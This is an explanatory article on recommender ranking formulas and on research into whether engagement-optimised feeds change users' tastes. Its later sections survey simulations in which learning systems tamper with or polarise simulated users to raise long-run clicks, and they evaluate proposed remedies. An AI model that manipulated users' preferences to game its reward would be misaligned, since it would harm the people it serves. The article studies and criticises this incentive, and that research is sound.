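# How recommender systems and engagement optimisation shape what people want and do

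## How a feed chooses what to show, and what counts as changing a desire

A recommender system is software that uses predictions about each user to choose and order the items they see. Recommender systems fill the main screens of social networks, video and music services, and online shops. Most learn from engagement, meaning the clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits that a platform can measure. Engineers usually tune them to increase measured engagement, which is called engagement optimisation. On social media, a recommender system produces an algorithmic feed. The older alternative, a chronological feed, lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first.

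When software accurately predicts what somebody will click, its predictions may reflect what that person already wanted, or the software may have helped to produce the want. Much of the dispute over recommender systems is about which of these is happening. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue that platforms change preferences as a side effect: they set out to change behaviour, and the changed behaviour then alters preferences. The paper calls for research and does not test this claim on a working platform. Designing such a test requires knowing something about how a feed works, then deciding what would count as a changed desire.

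### From 1,500 posts to one ordering

Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its "For You" timeline in March 2023, so that feed is unusually easy to describe. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt it for a simulation study and described its stages. When a user asked for the timeline, the software first gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts. About half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest came from accounts the user didn't follow, found through the network of past interactions and through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that put similar users and posts close together. A small statistical model then narrowed the pool. Next, a large neural network called the Heavy Ranker took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each candidate, it separately estimated how likely the user was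 to like the post, reply to it, repost it, click through to the author's profile, watch the video, or respond negatively.

The next step turned those probabilities into one number:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. In the 2023 version, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5. Suppose the system must rank two posts for one user, counting only likes and replies.

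| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.1175 |
| Post B | 2% | 3% | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.415 |

Post B ranks above post A, although the user is five times as likely to like A. If likes have a weight of 0.5, B ranks higher at any reply weight above 1.6, so the order would be the same with a reply weight far below 13.5.

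Li and Gao point out that estimating the chance of a reply is a forecasting task, whereas making a reply worth 27 likes is a judgement by the platform. They also stress that because the formula adds the terms, any kind of engagement can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. A post that nobody would answer can therefore still rank highly if it is predicted to get enough likes and reposts.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, but readers of the code often mistake the weights for points given to actions that have already happened. After X published a weight of −234 for reports in August 2026, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walk-through of the code, explains that this is wrong because the formula doesn't count a post's likes. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is usually tiny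 and must be multiplied by a large number to affect the ordering at all.

After scoring comes ordering, and after ordering comes the step that makes the process circular. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the code did not directly specify how to rank posts. Models learned that from records of how users had engaged with posts in the past. Today's feed produces the behaviour that trains tomorrow's model, and this cycle is the feedback loop. It also runs at a faster speed, since a user's recent actions are an input to the model and can shift the candidate pool before any retraining. The records have a built-in gap: they contain a user's responses only to things the system chose to show. If it never showed her opera, her silence about opera is no evidence that she dislikes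 it. (Whether this kind of training rewards a system for changing its users is a question that researchers have approached with mathematical models.)

### What platforms have published since

The 2023 weights are now out of date, and they were not stable even at the time. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an early analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, rather than 13.5. Narayanan observed that the company kept the formula outside the main code because engineers adjust it so often.

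X released a second version in January 2026. X (2026), in a description dated May 2026, says the system ranks posts from accounts a user follows and accounts they don't with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok-1 model. New weights followed in August. Social Media Today, reporting an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights are −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

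On those numbers post A scores 0.075 and post B 0.16, so B still wins, but by a smaller margin. Despite the large cut in the reply weight, the order of posts hardly changed when Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation (the rank correlation with the old order was 0.995). Changing the form of the sum had more effect. They compared the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sites with that of posts linking to high-credibility ones. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74.3% widened the gap in favour of the low-credibility posts. A rule that held a post back until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold narrowed it. These results come from a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, not a trial on X, but they suggest that outsiders who argue over individual weights may be focusing on the wrong part of the formula.

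According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code also adjusts the weighted sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third. If post B were its author's third in the batch, its score would fall from 0.16 to 0.07 and A would overtake it. If B were an original post by someone with whom the user shares a mutual follow, the reply weight would rise from 5 to 20 and B would score 0.61. The code also reserves a way for a little-seen post by a small account to rise in the ranking, which gives the system some information about items it would otherwise never show.

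By late November the weights had changed again. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another unofficial reading of the code, Mick found a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". He also found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note from X saying that ranking does not count predicted replies to such posts. With that label, post B would keep only the like term in its score and rank below post A. Mick could not confirm that the final switch for this rule was on. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the feed had once favoured replies but no longer did. Only measurements of the live feed can show how much replies matter in practice.

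Narayanan saw no sign that the 2023 formula predicted how long a user would pause on a post, and he counted that in its favour. By August 2026 X's formula included such a prediction, weighted at 0.004 per second, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. In October Elon Musk said X was working on better predictions of viewing time and of which posts people read to the end, though according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) the company had not explained how much weight these predictions would have. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* also lists the time a user will probably spend looking at a post among its significant predictions. The same page describes "Show more" and "Show less" buttons that temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it. Meta's *Ranking and content*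 describes how the system handles posts from friends, Pages and groups. It collects the available posts, considers thousands of signals and predicts what the user will find interesting.

None of this lets an outsider work out why a given person saw a given post. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers found the January release of little use for understanding how X works. X added pre-trained model files in May, but Narayanan thought data mattered much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same records will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of records. He also thought a platform could not publish its users' records without violating their privacy.

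### Attention, behaviour, beliefs and tastes

Suppose a user's feed starts to include videos about baking bread. She may look at them, which is a change in her attention. She may click, save recipes and buy a proofing basket, which is a change in her behaviour. She may come to think that home baking is cheap, or that everybody her age does it, which is a change in her beliefs. She may also come to want an evening of baking more than she did before, compared with other ways to spend the evening. This is a change of taste, or preference shift, and only this one of the four counts as changing what she wants.

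A feed has almost direct control over the first step, because it fills the screen. Its influence weakens with each later step, and evidence that it affects one step doesn't show that it affects the next. Researchers most easily confuse beliefs with tastes, since either can lead to the same purchase. Franklin and colleagues separate them using a distinction from philosophy of mind, in which cognitive states are about what the world is like and conative states are about what it ought to be like. A rough way to check which has changed is to tell the baker that flour and electricity cost more than a supermarket loaf. If she loses interest, the feed had changed a belief. If she keeps baking, a changed belief doesn't fully explain her interest.

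Psychologists also distinguish a desire, which concerns a single object, from a preference, which compares alternatives. The baker may enjoy crime dramas as much as she did last year but now prefer baking. Researchers who asked her only how much she likes crime dramas would miss this change. If they asked only which of the two she picks, they couldn't tell whether crime dramas had lost their appeal.

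Economists traditionally infer preferences from choices. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest she wants, and nearly all the data in the pipeline above is of this kind. A stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. People misreport their wants, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Choices can also be misleading, because people have limited time, knowledge and self-control. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong (one of those colleagues) and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both what an agent prefers and how rational it is, unless the observer adds assumptions about what the agent ought to do. A man who watches short videos until two in the morning may want to do exactly that, or he may want to sleep at eleven and be bad at stopping. The log is identical in both cases, and more data of the same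 kind would not distinguish them.

Industry mostly relies on users' choices. According to the same paper, developers have largely abandoned systems that draw on explicit ratings because these predicted behaviour less well. That standard is somewhat circular, because if success is measured by the next click, past clicks will naturally look like the better guide, whether or not the user would say her evening was well spent.

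Wanting something also differs from liking it. Wanting is the pull towards the next video, and liking is the satisfaction the video gives. The two usually go together, but somebody can reach for the phone forty times a day and enjoy few of the visits. Most engagement measures record something closer to wanting, because people click before they know whether they will like what they clicked on. Watch time has the same problem. Narayanan objected to predictions of pausing because they amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". Franklin and colleagues propose a definition of preference that includes every mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. That breadth is sensible for a new field but unhelpful for measurement, because the definition puts the automatic pull and the considered judgement under one name, and a feed could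 strengthen the first without changing the second.

A change of taste is not in itself a harm, since people acquire tastes from friends and teachers. But they may object to the new taste or to how they acquired it, and the same paper has a term for each kind of preference. Meta-preferences are preferences about what one's preferences should be, such as the wish not to crave cigarettes. Preference-change preferences concern how a preference came about. On one account the paper discusses, a taste is suspect if it formed through a process its owner never noticed, because she cannot correctly understand why she has it, while a taste she acquired by learning is acceptable. So two people could end up with the same love of sourdough and only one of them have a complaint. This moral question arises only once somebody has shown that the taste changed.

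### Three explanations for one rise in viewing

Suppose the baker watched two baking videos a week in January and twenty a week in June. At least three things could explain the increase.

The system may have learned a taste she already had, which is called preference discovery. She would have enjoyed baking videos all along, but it took time for the system to detect this or for her to realise it. Or the system may merely have shown her more baking videos. If her feed contained 20 a week in January and 200 a week in June, and she watched one in ten throughout, her consumption rose tenfold but her inclination to watch them did not change. Or her taste may have changed, so that she would now choose baking more often than in January from the same menu.

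The share of offered videos that she watches helps test the second explanation, but it can't settle whether she has changed. If the share rises from one in ten to one in three, extra supply cannot account for all of the rise, but discovery still could. The system may have learned that she cares about sourdough and not about wedding cakes, so the average baking video in her feed suits her better in June even if she has not changed.

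When someone has never experienced a thing, it is hard even in principle to tell whether they discovered a desire for it or their desires changed. Someone who adores her first oyster may always have had a taste for oysters, or may have acquired it by eating one. It is more useful to ask how much the effect depends on the person. If a push towards baking works only on people whose earlier choices hinted at it, discovery is the natural reading. If it works about equally well on people picked at random, and would have worked as well for pottery, the push probably created the desire. The same person can also go through more than one of these processes in turn. Showing people more of something leads them to watch more of it, and Franklin and colleagues collect psychological evidence that preference often follows behaviour. They add that people on average prefer activities they find easy, so someone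 who starts baking only because of exposure could come to like it after a few weekends of practice.

Researchers cannot use records from an ordinary platform, however many users they cover, to separate a change in supply from the discovery of an existing taste or a change in taste. The system supplies more of whatever it predicts a person will choose, so supply and apparent taste rise together. An audit, which measures a working platform from outside, can use artificial accounts with scripted behaviour. These accounts have no tastes to discover or change, so they isolate what the system supplies but don't show how people respond. Experiments that randomly assign real users to different feeds can show this. The groups start out alike, so a later difference between them comes from the feed rather than from earlier tastes or the season. But while the feeds still differ, people may watch more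 of something only because they are shown more of it. To tell whether tastes have changed, researchers need to have both groups choose from the same menu afterwards, preferably some weeks after the treatment has stopped.

Experimenters can rule out discovery most cleanly by picking recommendations at random or inventing the predicted rating that a person sees, because then the system has learned nothing about her. Li and Gao cite work by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues in which recommendations pulled consumers' own ratings towards the system's predictions. A shifted rating might still be a momentary effect of seeing the number on the screen, so the delay and the neutral menu matter in these experiments too. Researchers need surveys to learn whether people liked what they chose and whether they would choose to want it, because none of the behavioural designs can show this.

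## Mathematical models of systems that change their users

Researchers cannot tell from platform records whether a feed discovered its users' tastes or created them, so some AI safety researchers turned to simulations. They specified how a simulated user's tastes respond to what she sees, trained a learning algorithm to collect clicks from her, and examined what it learned to do. Much of this work explores a concern the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised in 2019, that software rewarded for predicting people correctly can also gain reward by making them more predictable.

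### A ten-showing example

Suppose a feed shows one item at a time, choosing either a calm or a sensational one. The user clicks a calm item with probability 0.5, however many she has seen. She clicks each of the first three sensational items with probability 0.4, but seeing them changes her, and she clicks later ones with probability 0.8.

A system that looks one step ahead picks a calm item, because the user's chance of clicking it is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for a sensational one. Those chances stay the same as long as she hasn't seen anything sensational, so the system keeps picking calm items and collects an average of 5.0 clicks over ten showings. A system that plans over all ten showings picks sensational items throughout, because her chance of clicking them rises to 0.8 after the first three, which gives an average of 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 clicks.

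| Showings planned for | Clicks from calm items | Clicks from sensational items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The first three sensational items cost the system 0.3 of a click in total, and each later one earns 0.3 more than a calm item would. The plan therefore breaks even at four showings and pays from the fifth. In general, if it takes $k$ showings to change the user, changing her pays over $n$ showings when

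$$k\,(c - s_0) < (n-k)\,(s_1 - c)$$

where $c$ is the click probability for calm items and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are those for sensational items before and after the change.

Engineers who want long-run engagement often use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. Instead of setting a fixed end point, they can give each reward $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If the showings never end, the sensational plan has the higher discounted total whenever $\gamma^3$ exceeds 0.25, or $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.63. Even a system that gives the tenth click less than 2% of the weight of the first can therefore favour the sensational plan.

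*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a user who can change once and cannot change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal plan over a long enough horizon includes the change. Here the two averages are 0.8 and 0.5. The initial loss of reward affects only how long the horizon has to be.

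In this literature, a system has an incentive to take a course of action if doing so would raise its score. The total can be 6.8 even if the system has no concept of taste and no aim concerning the user's taste.

Now suppose that she clicks the first three sensational items with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. The short-sighted system picks the sensational item every time, because 0.55 is higher than 0.5. By the fourth showing she has changed, and she clicks with probability 0.8. The system collects 3 × 0.55 + 7 × 0.8 = 7.25 clicks, the same number as the planner, and changes her just as much. It has no incentive to change her, because it ignores later clicks when it chooses an item. Someone watching only the feed and the clicks could not tell the two systems apart.

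### Early simulations, 2020 and 2021

In the example, the system knows all the probabilities. The first simulations used small algorithms and hand-built simulated users to test whether a learning algorithm would find the profitable strategy for itself.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. A news recommender can cause such a shift by altering what its users like, or by driving some users away so that those who remain are easier to predict. Driving users away does not change what anyone wants, but a study that tracked only the average user could mistake it for a change in what users like.

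A learner trained only on immediate reward normally behaves as if the incentive to cause such shifts did not exist. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this always holds. In one test, an agent played a repeated game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next, so an agent trained only on the current round's points should never cooperate. With ordinary training, agents almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents then often came to cooperate, although each was still trained only on current points, because the selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from earlier cooperation.

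The longer horizon only partly explained the result. Cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every round, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed the test, even without a selection step. Although the researchers had set it to ignore the future, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

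The same team built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always made a user more interested in its topic, and in which users came back more or less often depending on how well the top article suited them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift at a given level of accuracy appeared only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Krueger and colleagues stress that they wrote the drift into the environment, so their finding is only that a change in the training method increased it. Platforms have something like a selection step too, whenever staff try several versions of a ranking model and keep the one that brings people back most often. A ranker that looks one step ahead can sit inside a process that looks much further. (That is an analogy, and the experiments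 did not include such a case.)

A year later, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied a system that does plan ahead. It defines user tampering as shifting a user's opinions as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. A system exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. By this test, the ten-showing planner tampers when the opening probability is 0.4, because without the effect it would switch to calm items. At 0.55 neither system tampers, since both would show sensational items anyway.

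In one study, a simulated recommender chose 30 articles in a row for one of five users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other types. Drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, the researchers assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from her own side afterwards, up to a ceiling of 75%. A Q-learning system trained on these users learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed a left-leaning user centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed her leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles, which she was now more likely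 to click. It did the reverse with right-leaning users but did not try to polarise the centrist, whose preferences no article could change. The strategy also worked on four users who were not in the training set.

A crude rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because repeated training kept converging on tampering even though a mostly harmless policy was nearly as good. But the comparison also suggests that a designer who ruled out tampering in this small model would have given up very little reward.

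### Meta's model of preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), at Harvard and Facebook, developed the most mathematical of the early models in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They studied matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score $s$. The system converts the score into a predicted probability of a like, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and shows high-scoring items more often. After each response it adjusts the user's numbers.

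Their assumption about people is that somebody who leans towards an item likes it a little more than the system predicts, and somebody who leans away likes it a little less:

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the true probability of a like, and $\gamma$ measures how impressionable the user is (it is not a discount factor in this formula). The factor $\alpha$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The function $r$ gives the drift, which is strongest for mild leanings and fades for settled ones.

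With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the value used in most of the published simulations, a score of 0.5 gives a predicted probability of 62% and a true probability of 79%. Once the system predicts 79%, the formula gives a true probability of 85%, so the prediction never catches up. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary enough, the process has only one resting point, where the user has no leanings, and that any initial leaning grows away from it. They call this growth preference amplification.

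The proof is sound, but its conclusion that the user and the system never settle follows almost directly from the assumption that her interests always run slightly ahead of the system's estimate. The simulations are more informative about how far the process can go. When the researchers cut the share of "problematic" items from 1% of the catalogue to 0.1%, the chance of showing one to an interested user still kept rising, because ordinary items that resembled her early favourites led towards the problematic ones.

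The same paper reports a three-week trial on Facebook's video recommender with 37,000 users in each group. Videos with borderline nudity had made up more than a quarter of what each participant saw over a week. For the treatment group, the team multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw progressively fewer of them, and its interactions with content rose by up to 2%. (The company's blog summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), omits the "up to".) The trial measured impressions and interactions, so it cannot show that anyone's taste for these videos had grown. If anything, the result fits poorly with the idea that the system skilfully cultivates an appetite, because Facebook's recommender had been showing these people more of the videos than was good for its own engagement figures.

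### Three cures and their costs

The simplest proposal is to give the system a short horizon, so that it counts only the next click and has no incentive to change the user for the sake of later ones. This is enough to keep the feed calm when the opening probability is 0.4, but has no effect at 0.55. Short horizons also reward some kinds of influence that long ones would discourage. In Carroll and colleagues' model, clickbait wins the next click but erodes the user's trust, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. According to their paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A system with a short horizon also cannot do useful things that take several steps, such as teaching a difficult idea. The game in which agents learned to cooperate shows that a training process can be less short-sighted than its designers intended.

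In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep the long horizon but change which rewards count. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately steering it. A path-specific objective counts the rewards that the system's actions produce, except those that come from changing the delicate part. Ordinary training maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, the reward from action $a$ when the user's tastes $Z$ respond to that action. The path-specific version maximises $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, in which the user's tastes develop as they would have under some default action $\bar a$.

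With her tastes held where they started, sensational items score 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 over the ten showings and calm ones score 5.0, so the planner picks calm ones. The system can still respond if she develops a taste for sensational items somewhere else, which is an advantage over simply forbidding change. But if the probability for sensational items starts at 0.55 instead of 0.4, they score 5.5 against 5.0. The system then shows them, and her tastes change even though it has no incentive to change them.

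Farquhar and colleagues ran into this themselves when they tested their method in the toy news recommender from 2020. Averaged over 100 runs, users' interests drifted more slowly, and the recommender was about as accurate as before. Interests still drifted because the simulated users grew keener on whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that it can withstand unintended side effects. Designers can disprove stability by finding one bad case, but proving it is much harder.

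The rerun also tested an earlier remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits later from its own earlier actions. Krueger and colleagues had found that it worked in their simple tests but failed in the recommender. In the rerun, it reduced drift at first but had increased it by the end.

A path-specific objective also needs a quantity that nobody can observe. To score the fifth sensational item, a designer must know how often the user would click it if the first four had not changed her. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot measure this, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about human behaviour.

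The third cure compares where a system takes its users with some course of change that the designers trust. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call these trusted courses "safe shifts" and try two of them. One is no change at all from the user's initial tastes. The other is the change she would undergo with a feed that recommends at random, which stands in for having no recommender. They then train the system on a sum of three terms:

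$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Each term measures how much the user values the items she chose. The first uses the tastes she has now, the second her initial tastes, and the third the tastes she would have had with the random feed. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the safe shifts matter, and the experiments gave all three terms equal weight.

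In their simulation, a taste is a position on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random in two other regions, so that people who moved there would engage more. They also assumed, following a model from economics, that people gradually adopt tastes that their feed makes convenient to hold. The figures below are totals for ten-step runs on an arbitrary scale.

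| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with safe-shift terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system gained engagement by shifting nearly all users' preferences to the same point. Judged by their original preferences, the items users ended up with had no value to them. The short-sighted system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Adding the safe-shift terms removed most of this effect. The paper describes the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than under the long-term system, which a company already running such a system would notice. It was only about 8% lower than under the short-sighted system.

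A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from click histories in the simulation, and used it in place of the simulated users. A recommender trained only on this model did almost as well on the simulated users as one trained on them directly, with a combined score of 15.52 against 16.05. The model was much less accurate about a long-term system without the extra terms, estimating its combined score at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. It still ranked the two systems correctly, which is enough to choose between them, but a company that relied on its estimate would have underestimated the damage.

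### Earlier wants or later wants

Safe shifts treat departures from a trusted course as suspect, even those the user would welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to this approach and to path-specific objectives because neither accounts for users' meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. He would welcome a feed that changed his taste, but causal analysis of the feed could not distinguish that change from manipulation. They suggest that a recommender could explain how an item is likely to change a user and ask permission before showing it. They concede that the recommender might then learn to influence the meta-preferences instead.

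Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that the problem is more basic than the choice of baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores actions with one fixed reward function. If the user's wants change, there are several reward functions, and they can rank the same actions differently. In the example of the ten showings, suppose that clicks are a fair measure of what she values. By her earlier standard, ten sensational items are worth 4.0 and ten calm ones 5.0. By her later standard, they are worth 8.0 and 5.0, so neither feed is best by both standards.

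Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates the first step towards this at −100, but once changed he would rate every further step at +100. If a system maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step, it will convert him, because the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Most readers will side with the earlier Bob. If the items were instead lessons in a language he found tedious until he could read it, the numbers could be exactly the same, but most readers would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone is sometimes not enough to identify the right answer.

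They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user as she is at each moment | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final | The user as she ends up | Ignores every objection she had along the way |
| Initial | The user as she was at the start | Can lock her in, or leave her unhappy later |
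| Natural shifts | The user as she would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, with no influence on her course allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The user at each moment, one step at a time | Can still shift her, and performs worse |
| Privileged | One version of her, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose |
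| Unambiguous desirability | Every version she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Engagement-trained systems that plan ahead come closest to the real-time rule, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings to the final rule. The initial rule seems cautious but has the oddest failures. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and pull him back if he wavers. Asking him again every few months may not help, because the system will have kept his views the same and he will ask for more of the same content.

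The initial rule can even reward the system for changing someone. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. A system that optimises for his original wish pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable. The last rule in the table avoids such results by allowing only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

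### Users who resist, and users who find out

In the models described so far, users do little except respond to what they are shown. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West simulated users who choose among recommendations based on how much they value each item. Blindly following the recommendations led to niche and extreme material, but users who could choose rarely picked it, so the recommender learned to show it less. This decline resulted from what the model assumed about users, since the software had no safeguard against extreme content.

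*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who can notice that the system is changing her. Her opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, her new opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion, the opinions of people around her and the recommended item. If she doesn't click, the item drops out of the average and her innate opinion pulls her back. The model bases this pull on hedonic adaptation, the psychological finding that people tend to return to a baseline.

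When a user has no neighbours, her own last opinion takes their place in the average. In an example with weights of 0.4 for the innate opinion, 0.3 for the last opinion and 0.3 for the item, her innate opinion is 0 and the feed always recommends 1. If she clicks every time, her opinion rises to about 0.43 and stays there. If she then stops clicking, it falls to 0.18 after one step and 0.08 after two. Even a user who clicks on everything settles well short of 1, whereas in the Facebook researchers' model any leaning grows without settling. The results differ because the first model pulls users back towards their innate opinions, while the Facebook model pushes them further away.

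A reactive user in this model clicks less whenever her opinion has moved too far from her innate opinion, the one she started with. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her innate opinion, her clicking rate falls to zero in the long run. The feed can then affect her only through friends who keep clicking. She also loses whatever she would have enjoyed in the feed, so this policy suits only people who care enough about keeping their opinions. To follow it, she must know what her innate opinion was, notice the drift and be able to stop clicking. Models of weak self-control don't assume that she can stop.

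A baseline also changes the planner's calculation, because how much a system can gain by changing people depends heavily on how long the change lasts. Suppose the user in the ten-showing example had a 0.8 chance of clicking for only one showing before reverting, and then needed three more sensational items to change again. Each cycle of four showings would bring an expected 3 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.0 clicks, the same as four calm items, so the system would have no incentive to change the user.

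A still more basic alternative is preference discovery: she might click more after three sensational items because she has found out that she enjoys them. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, build a model on this idea. A consumer has fixed tastes $\beta$ that she does not know. When she consumes a bundle of goods $x$ she experiences

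$$u = \alpha + x'\beta + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is a known baseline and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. She estimates $\beta$ from everything she has consumed so far, in the same way that a statistician fits a regression. Her choices follow the estimate, so they can shift a good deal while $\beta$ stays where it was.

What she learns depends on how the goods are combined. If every thriller she watches also stars the same actor, she cannot tell which of the two she likes. She learns most when goods are served one at a time. A provider who knows her mistakes can stop her from learning. For example, if she overrates thrillers by one point and underrates documentaries by one point, a bundle with equal amounts of each gives her, on average, the enjoyment she expected, so she has no reason to correct either estimate. A provider who knows only her history can slow her learning by bundling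 goods that are already popular and often appear together, and can speed it up by breaking those combinations.

This consumer never forgets a bundle and draws only correct statistical inferences, so she is hardly more realistic than Bob. But unlike the others, the model separates people's tastes from their beliefs about those tastes. A platform can have a lasting influence on what people choose without changing their tastes, by controlling which of their mistaken guesses about what they like they get to test. Exposure that looks like manipulation in a click log can also be the only way for someone to learn what she likes, and experiments with real listeners and viewers can examine whether this happens.

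### From simulated users to working platforms

A model of this kind can show that, if users respond in a certain way and a system trains on a certain reward, changing its users would increase that reward, but not that any deployed system behaves this way. Some of what these models assume certainly exists in practice. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites reinforcement learning work at YouTube and Meta that improved the performance of real recommenders. The formula that X published, by contrast, adds up predicted reactions to one post at a time, which makes it more like the short-sighted system, although engineers may in effect be making it optimise over a longer period by repeatedly retuning the weights.

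The weaker part of the argument is how users respond. Carroll and colleagues say that they designed their environment so that a long-term system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how often harmful influence on preferences happens in practice. The tampering simulation had three sources and only one way to influence users, and the algorithm could train on the same five simulated users as often as it needed. On a real platform, an item shown in March may have some small effect on clicks in May, mixed in with everything else that has happened to the user since. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner can fail to act on an incentive because it lacks data or capacity, or by chance. Improving the predictions may also be an easier way to raise engagement than changing users.

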